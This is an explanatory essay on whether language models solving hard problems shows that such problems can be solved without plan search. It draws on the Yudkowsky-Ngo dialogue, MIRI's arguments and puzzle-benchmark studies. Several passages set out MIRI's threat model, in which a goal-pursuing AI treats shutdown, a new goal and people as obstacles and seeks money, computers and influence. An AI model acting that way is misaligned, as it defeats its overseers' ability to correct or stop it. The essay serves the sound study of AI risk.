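# Does language models' problem-solving show that hard problems can be solved without searching for plans?

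## The claim about plan search and the objection from language models

Plan search means solving a problem by generating possible courses of action, predicting the result of each, scoring the results, and choosing a course that scores well. Chess programs work like this, and people sometimes do too when they plan a journey or a proof. Whether hard problems can be solved any other way matters a good deal in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Some of the most pessimistic writers think that any system able to solve sufficiently hard and new problems must search for plans, which this section calls the necessity claim. They infer from it that an AI able to cure a disease that human researchers have failed to cure will also act like something with goals, and will treat people who get in the way of those goals as obstacles.

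Large language models are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. Developers train them mainly to predict text, yet the models write working software and solve difficult mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Such models mostly answer the question and stop. Critics ask why we should believe that hard problems require a goal if these models can solve them with no visible goal of their own.

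### The claim as Yudkowsky put it

Both the claim and the objection appear in a written conversation that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo held in September 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that avoiding this outcome might be easier than MIRI's warnings suggested. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated.

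Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that were much better than humans at understanding the world and much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant that they would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned something very new about intelligence if certain problems turned out not to be search problems, namely those of "searching for states that get fed into a result function", whose output a second function then scores. His usual term was "consequentialism", by which he meant selecting actions for their predicted results, not the moral theory of that name. He used more abstract wording here because he had found that people who heard the usual term pictured one textbook design and then proposed another design as an exception.

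Let *x* be a candidate, *f*(*x*) its predicted result and *s*(*f*(*x*)) the score of that result. Plan search looks for an *x* that makes *s*(*f*(*x*)) high. Suppose a driver must reach the station by 9:00 and has three candidate routes. The driver predicts arriving at 8:50 by the bridge, 8:55 through the town centre and 8:59 by the ring road. Scoring each route by the minutes to spare gives 10, 5 and 1, so the driver chooses the bridge. Then the radio reports that the bridge has closed. The predicted arrival by that route moves to 9:20, its score falls to minus 20, and the driver goes through the town centre instead. The driver doesn't need a rule about bridge closures, because comparing the routes again with the new prediction is enough to find another way to the same destination.

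Mathematicians do something similar when they choose a lemma, a smaller result to prove on the way to a larger one. Suppose the larger result is that there are infinitely many primes. One candidate lemma is that every prime above 2 is odd, which is easy to prove but doesn't help. Another is that a prime always lies between any whole number above 1 and its double. This would immediately prove the theorem, but it is harder to prove than the theorem itself. A third is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. This is easy to prove, and it is enough to prove the theorem, because multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list. The mathematician compares these candidates by predicting what would follow from each lemma and how much work it would take to prove, and the third scores best.

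A student who learned that proof at school can write it out without searching, and the result looks the same as if they had searched for it. Much of the dispute over language models arises because a correct answer does not show whether the system searched, remembered, or did something in between.

Yudkowsky also would not accept the word "necessity" without qualification. When Ngo paraphrased him as holding that an AI able to solve such tasks "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that "very very little is universally necessary" across all possible designs. His claim was about what present methods would probably produce first. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars. A system that can drive red cars but not blue ones is possible in principle, but the first one that training finds will almost certainly drive both. He also asked readers not to present any single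 point from the conversation as his main idea. Soares added that Yudkowsky saw the points about consequentialism more as background facts, which came up so often because other people disputed them.

### Why a book of rules would not be enough

The argument for the claim came out of an exchange about obedience, in which Ngo proposed that a mind might follow rules as naturally as it pursues outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to reach. People write regulations because they don't trust officials who have only the goal, so they work out the consequences themselves and give the officials their conclusions as rules. But a rulebook that worked would need an "if you observe this, do that" entry for every situation, and would be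 too big for anyone to write or hold, whereas a mind that models the world and searches for its own actions doesn't need one.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave an updated version in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a driver who memorises turns ("sharp left at the gas station") with one who learns the street map. As a rough illustration, a town with 100 addresses has 9,900 ordered pairs of start and destination. If any of 20 streets may be closed on a given day, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of closures. A complete list of routes would need more than ten billion entries, while a map with a note of today's closures fits on a sheet of paper. On their account, the change from memorised rules to a map and a planner can be gradual, and each step is already useful, which is why natural selection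 kept producing animals with a little more foresight.

This is a good argument against lists, but it is weaker against rules that share structure. A driver with no map who has learned to keep the river on the left and turn uphill at the church can make thousands of journeys, some of them new, by following those two rules and without predicting anything. Whether problems at the frontier of science can be compressed in this way is an empirical question. Yudkowsky made an exception for a nonhuman mind with a memory large and perfect enough to hold the rules, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers is at least a step in that direction. He also thought that training would not stop at such rules. Hard problems break into many subproblems, he told Ngo, and patterns that overlap and work together across all of them are easier to find than a separate trick for each. He thought those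 shared patterns make a general planner.

### How the claim feeds the argument for danger

*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 case that AI threatens human extinction, describes solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. An AI behaves this way if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares also define "wanting" in terms of behaviour in their *Resources for Chapter 3*. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program. When an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish switches to another that still aims at checkmate. This report uses "goal pursuit" to mean behaviour that keeps steering towards one outcome when circumstances or obstacles change.

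If only plan search solves hard problems, companies that want them solved will build systems that search well, and MIRI argues that such systems would be dangerous. The search ranks actions by how well they serve the outcome. If an AI's goal is to get a ball up a hill, MIRI argues, a person in the path is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Shutting the AI down or giving it a new goal would also stop the ball, so those count as obstacles too. Money, computers and influence help with almost any outcome, so the search would tend to favor plans that acquire them. None of this requires malice. The danger would be much smaller if developers could reliably choose the outcome, but MIRI thinks they are nowhere near being able to.

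Soares, in notes he wrote after the 2021 dialogue, argued that the danger lies in the plan itself. A plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time anyone carried it out, whatever competitors did, must contain ways of noticing trouble and correcting course. He compared such plans to a laser that can refocus through fog and find its way around mirrors. People who try to switch the system off are one more obstacle for the plan to overcome. An observer can infer from the theory that a plan this good is aimed at something, but not what it is aimed at.

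The whole argument depends on its first step. If a system can cure cancer the way the student recites the proof about primes, we could have the cure without the danger. This is why the dispute about how language models work internally has become so important.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its task, according to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is to "assign as much probability mass to the next token as possible". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to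 the token that actually came next. If the text runs "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

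The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions in the style of an exam paper, since either could plausibly come next.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward tracks what people prefer. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR), it goes to outputs that a program can verify, such as a correct solution or code that passes its tests. RLVR matters for the necessity claim because it scores a model on whether its solution works, rather than on how well it predicts what somebody wrote, as pretraining does. This is closer to the pressure that pessimists expect to produce planning.

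Many recent models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real AI responses, that uses a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer. A model with written reasoning went through the clues, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on a coffee bean. This is a modest search over answers rather than actions, and it is visible in the model's text.

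### Training optimises, and the trained model may or may not

Two processes could count as search here, and people often conflate them when arguing about language models. One is training, which adjusts the model's weights until its outputs score well. The other is whatever the finished model does when someone gives it a problem. Training is optimisation by construction, but whether the finished model does any optimisation when it works on a problem is an empirical question.

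In a footnote to *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to distinguish what a machine does from what its makers do. The engineers wanted fame and promotion, and Deep Blue searched the tree of chess moves. It would be a mistake to think that the engineers searched the tree or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous. A process that optimises can also produce something that does not optimise, such as a thermostat. An engineer predicted what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F, but the thermostat itself just contains a strip of metal that bends.

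It can also produce something that optimises for a different goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* applies this to people. Evolution shaped brains for reproduction, but a monk can use his to choose celibacy. Learning to predict the next sensory input also shaped brains, and a child may learn to add partly because addition helps predict the teacher's next word. Yet someone adding three and three is not thinking about prediction. By the same reasoning, "it only predicts the next token" describes the pressure that formed a language model but doesn't settle what the model learned to do.

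Searching for a plan and following rules can be hard to tell apart from outside, as Ngo and Yudkowsky found when they discussed where the consequentialism is in a cat. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments are made all over its brain. Later those adjusted parts fire without any obvious search, and they all happen to point towards catching the mouse. Yudkowsky said the search had happened earlier, in the loop of failure and adjustment, so anyone looking for it in the cat's brain during the pounce might be looking in the wrong place. He still counted the whole cat as a "baby consequentialist". A sceptic could accept every fact in that account and still say that the cat is following rules when it pounces.

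### Ngo's objection and Yudkowsky's first answer

Ngo had asked about an AI trained only to prove theorems, which he thought could go far beyond human level without goals about the real world. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that skill at tasks like mathematics is closely tied to trying to achieve real-world outcomes. Ngo said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, was some evidence against this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks "while still not being very agentic".

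GPT-3 also supported Yudkowsky's side of an older argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for many separate domains. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if nobody could get language models to reason without first training them to act in complex environments. The objection has evidence behind it because the two views predicted different orders of events, and the result could have gone against it. In fact, a kind of reasoning arrived before agency.

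Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was a complicated case, an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He thought Ngo underrated how much theorem-proving has in common with making hand axes and manipulating people, because Ngo did not know what the deeper skill behind all three consists of. In his view, GPT-3 did not seem agentic because training had not yet reached that skill, so it was an example of easier problem-solving rather than of hard problem-solving without plan search.

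Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to networks like GPT-3 would not lead to general intelligence, precisely because GPT-3 was not agentic, though he said he could be wrong. He noted that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, whereas one can do this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. When Ngo spoke of shallow understanding, Yudkowsky suggested testing for it by showing the system an example slightly outside its data and watching it fail. He wanted to add that a model might learn 27 times 18 without learning the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but acknowledged that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown the two to be closely related. Soares also admitted that GPT had surprised him and that shallow patterns might continue to do so.

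This was a reasonable reply to GPT-3 in 2021, since the model was erratic and lost track during longer work. But the meaning of "shallow" can be stretched. Yudkowsky allowed that shallow patterns combined with enough search might even prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and he thought that predicting text about goal-directed reasoning would not get around the difficulty. Without an independent measure of depth, each new success can be called one more shallow pattern, and the claim no longer rules anything out.

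By 2025 MIRI had changed its emphasis. It observed that people who see little goal-oriented behavior in ChatGPT also tend to find it bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. MIRI argued that the two are connected, so models should look more goal-oriented as they improve at long tasks. It cited OpenAI's o1, an early model with written reasoning, as both better at planning and more tenacious than its predecessors. This is a better reply than the one about shallow patterns because it predicts that performance on long tasks and goal-oriented behavior will increase together, and both can be measured.

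A newer form of the objection appears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. He can observe the models closely, but he also has a stake in the answer. He writes that one hidden assumption of the pessimistic case is that models pursue one narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He reports that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task, so it need not work out the method from the goal alone. He still takes the danger seriously, since models are becoming more coherent over long tasks and some of the strange behaviours that training produces may turn out to be both persistent and destructive.

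### Three strengths of the claim

People who argue about the necessity claim are often defending or attacking different versions of it. It helps to separate three, in falling order of strength:

- **(a)** A system that solves hard, new problems must itself search for plans, and will have goals of its own.
- **(b)** Search must happen somewhere in the process that produces the solution, but the system that solves the problem need not have goals of its own.
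- **(c)** Only open-ended action in the world requires search. Self-contained problems may not, however hard they are.

The argument for danger is simplest with (a), which MIRI nearly asserts by calling goal-orientedness "very close to necessary" for superintelligence. But even defenders of (a) are unsure which problems require a driven AI. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence and strategy, and answer "possibly", since some simple drug might do it. They think cancer is more likely to need a driven AI, and ageing more likely still. A model that solved a truly hard and new problem while showing no goal pursuit beyond its task would be a counterexample to (a), and language models look most like a counterexample here.

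Ngo's own position in the dialogue fits (b). He described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes out a plan, without caring whether anyone carries it out. He said such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that the planner might be somewhat safer, but he thought the difference was small, because one line of code could make it dangerous by feeding it the real situation and connecting its output to something that acts. He insisted that "it's the work you're trying to do" that is consequentialist, whatever system does it. He also granted that a mathematician built like GPT-3 might work if an outer framework, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, directed the search. That arrangement still involves search, but the network doesn't need goals. Evidence that a model lacks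 goals therefore doesn't refute (b). Refuting it would require showing a hard problem solved with no search in the model, in its written reasoning, in the software around it, or in the people and training that prepared it.

The comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, illustrate (c). The post argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve gathering resources in ways hostile to human values. Ngo replied that the same argument clearly fails for winning a chess game against a grandmaster, though he was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy. This leaves open what decides the cases in between, such as founding a billion-dollar company. Another commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably settle the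 Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding the company is both tricky and closely tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that degree of trickiness rather than at half or ten times as much, and got no precise answer.

Yudkowsky described a similar gradient in the 2021 dialogue. Pure mathematics lacks an important structural feature, because it need not describe anything on Earth. Interpreting data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran requires modeling the world. Designing the next experiment also requires planning, since the scientist must search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between the hypotheses. A language model's proof of a famous theorem is therefore not a problem for someone who holds only (c). It would be a problem if a model ran a laboratory for a year, through broken equipment and failed experiments,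 with no sign of search in what it did.

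## Where the search could be when a model solves a problem

A language model can produce a correct solution without comparing it with any other. Suppose a user asks it to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The network computes probabilities for the next token through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. Software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text through the network again. After a few dozen passes, the model has produced the complete answer, x = 2 or x = 3.

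A pupil meeting such an equation for the first time has to search for two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6, perhaps trying 1 and 6 before 2 and 3. The model can skip this search because its pretraining text contained many worked factorisations, and training adjusted the weights to make the right numbers likely. All equations share the same weights, so these adjustments are more than a list of answers and may carry over to an equation that nobody has written down. By the time the user asks, the good continuation is already the likely one, and the software only has to select it. The probabilities rank possible next tokens by how likely they are to come next in the text, and don't predict what would happen if somebody acted on it.

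### Run-time and stored optimisation

Beren Millidge described this difference in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (2022), a post he wrote at the AI company Conjecture. In direct optimisation, the system works out a good response to each new situation at run time, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position. In amortised optimisation, someone first collects problems and good solutions to them, then trains a network to map the problems to the solutions. Collecting the solutions takes a lot of work, but each later problem takes only a run of the network, so the initial work is spread over every use. "Run-time" and "stored" optimisation are plainer names for the two.

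In the notation used earlier for plan search, a run-time optimiser searches for the candidate *x* with the highest score *s*(*f*(*x*)) for each new problem *q*. Stored optimisation starts from pairs (*q*, *x\**), where *x\** is a solution found earlier. Training chooses weights *w* that make the average of *L*(*x\**, *g_w*(*q*)) small, where *g_w*(*q*) is the network's output and *L* measures how far it is from *x\**. The trained network's answer to a new problem is then *g_w*(*q*). Computing it doesn't involve the scoring function *s*, although *s* may have been used to choose the training examples.

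A chess network can play well without searching during the game if it has learned from an engine that already searched. As Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) points out, chess is too big to search naively or to memorise, so the strongest engines combine search with a network that estimates how good a position is. DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to approximate a strong engine's judgments. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), it reached grandmaster strength without search. Someone who saw only its moves would naturally think it was looking ahead.

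Stored optimisation has limits that run-time optimisation lacks. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas a network without search has to train on millions of games. Millidge argues that asking a future GPT for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment cannot work even in theory, because a better predictor of today's text only becomes better at producing what people today would guess. This argument is good for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because that training can find and store solutions that no person wrote.

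Millidge also thought the difference matters for safety. With more computing power, a run-time optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while a stored one should stay close to its training data. Commenters on the post doubted that this makes stored optimisation benign, since a dataset can also contain dangerous behaviour. Millidge expected advanced AI to mix the two, as people do. We handle familiar tasks mostly by habit and plan when a task is new and we have the energy.

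### Six places to look

One version of the necessity claim is only that solving a hard problem requires search somewhere in the process. That search could happen in many places, and several of them may contribute to the same answer.

| Place | What the search would consist of | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Adjusting weights, and in reinforcement learning also trying out solutions, until good answers become likely | The model answers at once, more time adds little, and accuracy falls on problems unlike the training data |
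| One pass through the network | Comparing possible continuations internally before the next token appears | Researchers find the alternatives inside the network, and altering them alters the answer |
| The written reasoning | Proposing, testing and dropping candidates in text | The text contains rejected candidates, harder problems need more of it, and accuracy falls if someone cuts it |
| An outer loop | Software that samples many attempts and keeps the best | Logs of discarded attempts, and lower accuracy when only the first attempt counts |
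| The user | A person who rejects bad answers, gives hints and asks again | The first answer is wrong, and the hints contain part of the solution |
| The people who wrote the data | Trial and error before somebody published the method | A close match in the training text, and failure on similar problems that few people have written about |

People disagree most about whether search can happen within a single pass through the network. Millidge thought powerful search would be hard to fit there, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and cannot loop or branch. A commenter replied that the space of such networks is very large and that nobody knows what search requires. Millidge also mentioned that language models can learn to fit a straight line to examples in their prompt, perhaps by running something like an optimisation algorithm inside the pass. Settling the disagreement will take evidence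 from interpretability research, which examines the network's internal workings, because behaviour alone isn't enough.

Written reasoning lets a model go beyond the fixed number of steps in a single pass. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so it can write down a candidate solution, detect a problem with it several passes later and try another. Millidge called this a very basic form of direct optimisation.

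### Sampling and checking is a search

An outer loop can be very simple. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and that someone samples *k* independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one is correct, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in a hundred attempts, 63% in a thousand, and 99% in about 4,600. More attempts help only where *p* is above zero, and an average over many problems can hide those where it is zero. Suppose *p* is 0.002 on half of the problems in a test and zero on the other half. The average for one attempt is again 0.001, but a thousand attempts at each problem will solve only about 43% of them, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.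 Researchers also use pass@k to compare base models with trained ones.

A correct attempt among a thousand is of little use unless something can pick it out. In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs could do this, and in software, a set of tests could. The model and the checker together generate candidates, score each one 1 or 0, and keep one that scored 1. This is a search with a scoring function, even if the network itself never compares two solutions. It is a search over answers, because the checker examines the proof and not its effects on the world. If the candidates were plans for running a company, the checker would have to predict what each plan would lead to, and the same process would be a full plan search.

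Even so, the loop of generating and checking attempts may do only a small part of the narrowing from all possible strings to a correct proof. Keeping one attempt in a thousand narrows the possibilities by a factor of a thousand. But a random string of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10^2,500 of matching a given 500-token proof. Even if an enormous number of different proofs would be correct, the network has done nearly all the narrowing before the checker runs.

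Developers can also change where the search happens. A commenter on Millidge's post compared two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores answers. One is to sample many answers each time and keep the one with the highest score. The other is to use the scores in training, so that the model gives a high-scoring answer on its first attempt. Developers could also run the sampling loop for a month and train the next model on the highest-scoring answers. Someone examining the new model as it runs might then find no search, even though its answers depend on the earlier search.

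In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected some loop of this kind. He said that an AI mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's. In AlphaZero, a network suggests promising moves and estimates how good positions are, while ordinary software builds the search tree and decides which branch to explore next. Yudkowsky thought such a framework might be powerful enough without being reflective, so he found a superhuman, non-agentic theorem-prover plausible.

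A proof found by sampling thousands of attempts and checking them therefore fits what Yudkowsky said in 2021, even though independent sampling is much cruder than AlphaZero's search. Nothing learned from one failed attempt guides the next. A proof that a model finds in one long piece of written reasoning fits less well. If there was a search, the network's own text directed it, without an outer framework. Users of newer models can also ask for more samples or allow longer reasoning, so the contrast he drew between GPT-3 and programs with an adjustable search depth has largely disappeared.

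### Tower of Hanoi and the limits of stored solutions

Researchers can use puzzles to find out where stored solutions fail, because they can make a puzzle longer without changing its rules and check every move with a program. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

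A player who knows the trick can solve the Tower of Hanoi without searching, although the puzzle looks like a test of planning. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which is to move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. Another rule gives the disk for any move directly. If the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, shows which disk to move, counting from the smallest. Move 1 is 1 in binary, so the smallest disk moves. Move 2 is 10, so the second smallest moves. Move 3 is 11, so the smallest moves again, and move 4 is 100, so the third smallest moves.

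Training on solutions does not guarantee that a network will find such a rule. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), the best small network trained on a block-stacking puzzle solved 97% of the validation puzzles and 81% of those outside the range of its training data. On the Tower of Hanoi, the networks solved only the one-disk case, which takes a single move. The paper's explanation is that a flat mapping cannot represent the recursive procedure. This is doubtful because the binary rule picks each disk without recursion. A safer conclusion is that a suitable rule exists but these small networks did not learn it.

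In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a public dispute about much larger models by reporting that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses as puzzles get larger. The Apple team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini without code tools. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

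The same experiments produced some of the clearest evidence of search in written reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every intermediate solution from Claude's reasoning and checked it with a simulator. On puzzles of moderate difficulty, wrong solutions tended to come first and correct ones later, as one would expect from trial and error. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution.

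In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Models sometimes said they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long, and some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original test had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also conceded that an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so the models' accuracy collapses well before they reach the limit. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and added that the first mistake usually comes early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

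Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offered the simpler explanation that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. But a constant error rate cannot fully explain the results. A model that made one mistake in every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half of the time, and Claude was almost perfect on it. The error rate must therefore grow with the size of the puzzle. Still, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the general idea. Its experiments used shuffled disk labels to rule out memorised solutions and supplied the binary rule, and accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if random errors were accumulating.

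If execution is the problem, better error correction should solve it, and in November 2025 it did. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a model for one move at a time and samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. In the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong one, if the model is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins the vote with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). At *p* = 0.99, requiring a three-vote lead would give the whole run about a 34% chance of success, and a four-vote lead about 99%. Small models without written reasoning were good enough. The researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, so the system didn't have to discover a plan.

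Researchers thus learned a lot about execution from the dispute, but little about search. River crossing is more informative about search. In the Apple version, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, but Claude typically went wrong after about four. In the Tower of Hanoi, it could make around a hundred correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. We would expect Claude to do worse on rarer puzzles if the people who wrote the training text did much of the searching.

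When a model can run code, the program it writes can do the searching. Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o and o4-mini run Python, and on puzzles with up to five pairs, both typically wrote a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. That search would have taken too long with 20 pairs, so the models tried other methods. GPT-4o carried out a plausible but wrong one, whereas o4-mini simulated its first method, found that it failed and switched to one that worked.

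### The 8-puzzle and the results that followed

Sliding-tile puzzles have no rule as short as the one for the Tower of Hanoi. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Schepanowski and Ling tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so an ordinary program can search all of them quickly. The models could not use code. When asked for full solutions to 50 puzzles, GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one of three prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

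The researchers then gave the models a list of the valid moves and asked for only the next one, updating the board after each reply. None of the four models solved a puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial. GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves on average and got only about six moves closer to the goal. The set-up made planning harder in one respect, so these failures may not reflect a complete absence of planning. The prompt contained the current board and the previous move, so a model could not carry a plan from one call to the next or know which earlier positions it had visited. To plan, it had to work out a route again for each move, and the results show that the models did not do this reliably.

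GPT-5-Thinking did much better, reaching 68%, when the researchers' software returned the board to the last valid position after a failure, explained the mistake and revealed how many moves the shortest solution needed. The model got up to three more attempts. Successful runs averaged 24 minutes and 49 moves, though 21 moves would have been enough. The loop of resets and retries around the model was doing part of the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their best score, 18%, when the software only saved their progress and asked again.

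Newer models have overturned the broader conclusion that language models cannot plan without tools. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every plan with a program. In a 2026 extension of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the plans had more than 200 steps. The 8-puzzle was not among the domains, but other tests show a similar rise. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which covers 20 kinds of logic puzzle, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and scores rose steeply from about November 2025.

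An outer system still helps some models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 77% of a set of planning tasks on its own and 92% inside a pipeline built on PDDL, the formal language that planning researchers use. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

Corrêa and colleagues also tried to separate planning from recall by replacing every name in the tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, but in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. It also wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. We would expect this if the model were searching in its written reasoning, though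 it may have used some of the extra text to keep track of meaningless names.

The model did not always write out a search. In the block-stacking domain, it often put every block on the table and built the goal from there, a well-known method that doesn't require comparing alternatives. The scores on the unscrambled tasks also suggest this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the same actions repeat, while the best conventional planner in that domain solved 38. In Sokoban, where one careless push can trap a box permanently, it solved 15, while the best conventional planner solved 22.

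## How much of the ability comes from pretraining

The models that did best on those planning tasks had a great deal of training after pretraining. Much of it was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct results rather than good prediction. If the ability appears only after developers reward working solutions, the models' success is roughly what someone who accepts the necessity claim would expect, and the critics' case depends on what base models can do.

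Pretraining may already give a model the solutions, though, and reward may only make the model produce them more often. In that case, most of the objection still holds.

### Byrnes's example, counted in bits

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) puts numbers on the view that nearly all of a language model's ability comes from pretraining. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that today's language models get their abilities mainly by imitating people, and that later kinds of AI will not. In his "somewhat-made-up example", someone asks a model for a difficult proof, and he guesses how likely a correct answer would be after each stage of training.

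We can compare the stages in bits, counting each doubling of the probability as one bit. A stage that raises the probability from *p* to *q* then contributes log₂(*q*/*p*) bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^−50 | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning on ratings | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
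| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Byrnes credits pretraining with 99% of the ability, although his figures give 95%. He also argues that post-training changes the weights little. Training on ratings uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers set it up to keep the weights close to their pretrained values. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses more computing power, but he thinks most of it goes to generating attempts. He therefore sees post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, though he adds that this may stop being true if developers scale it up enough.

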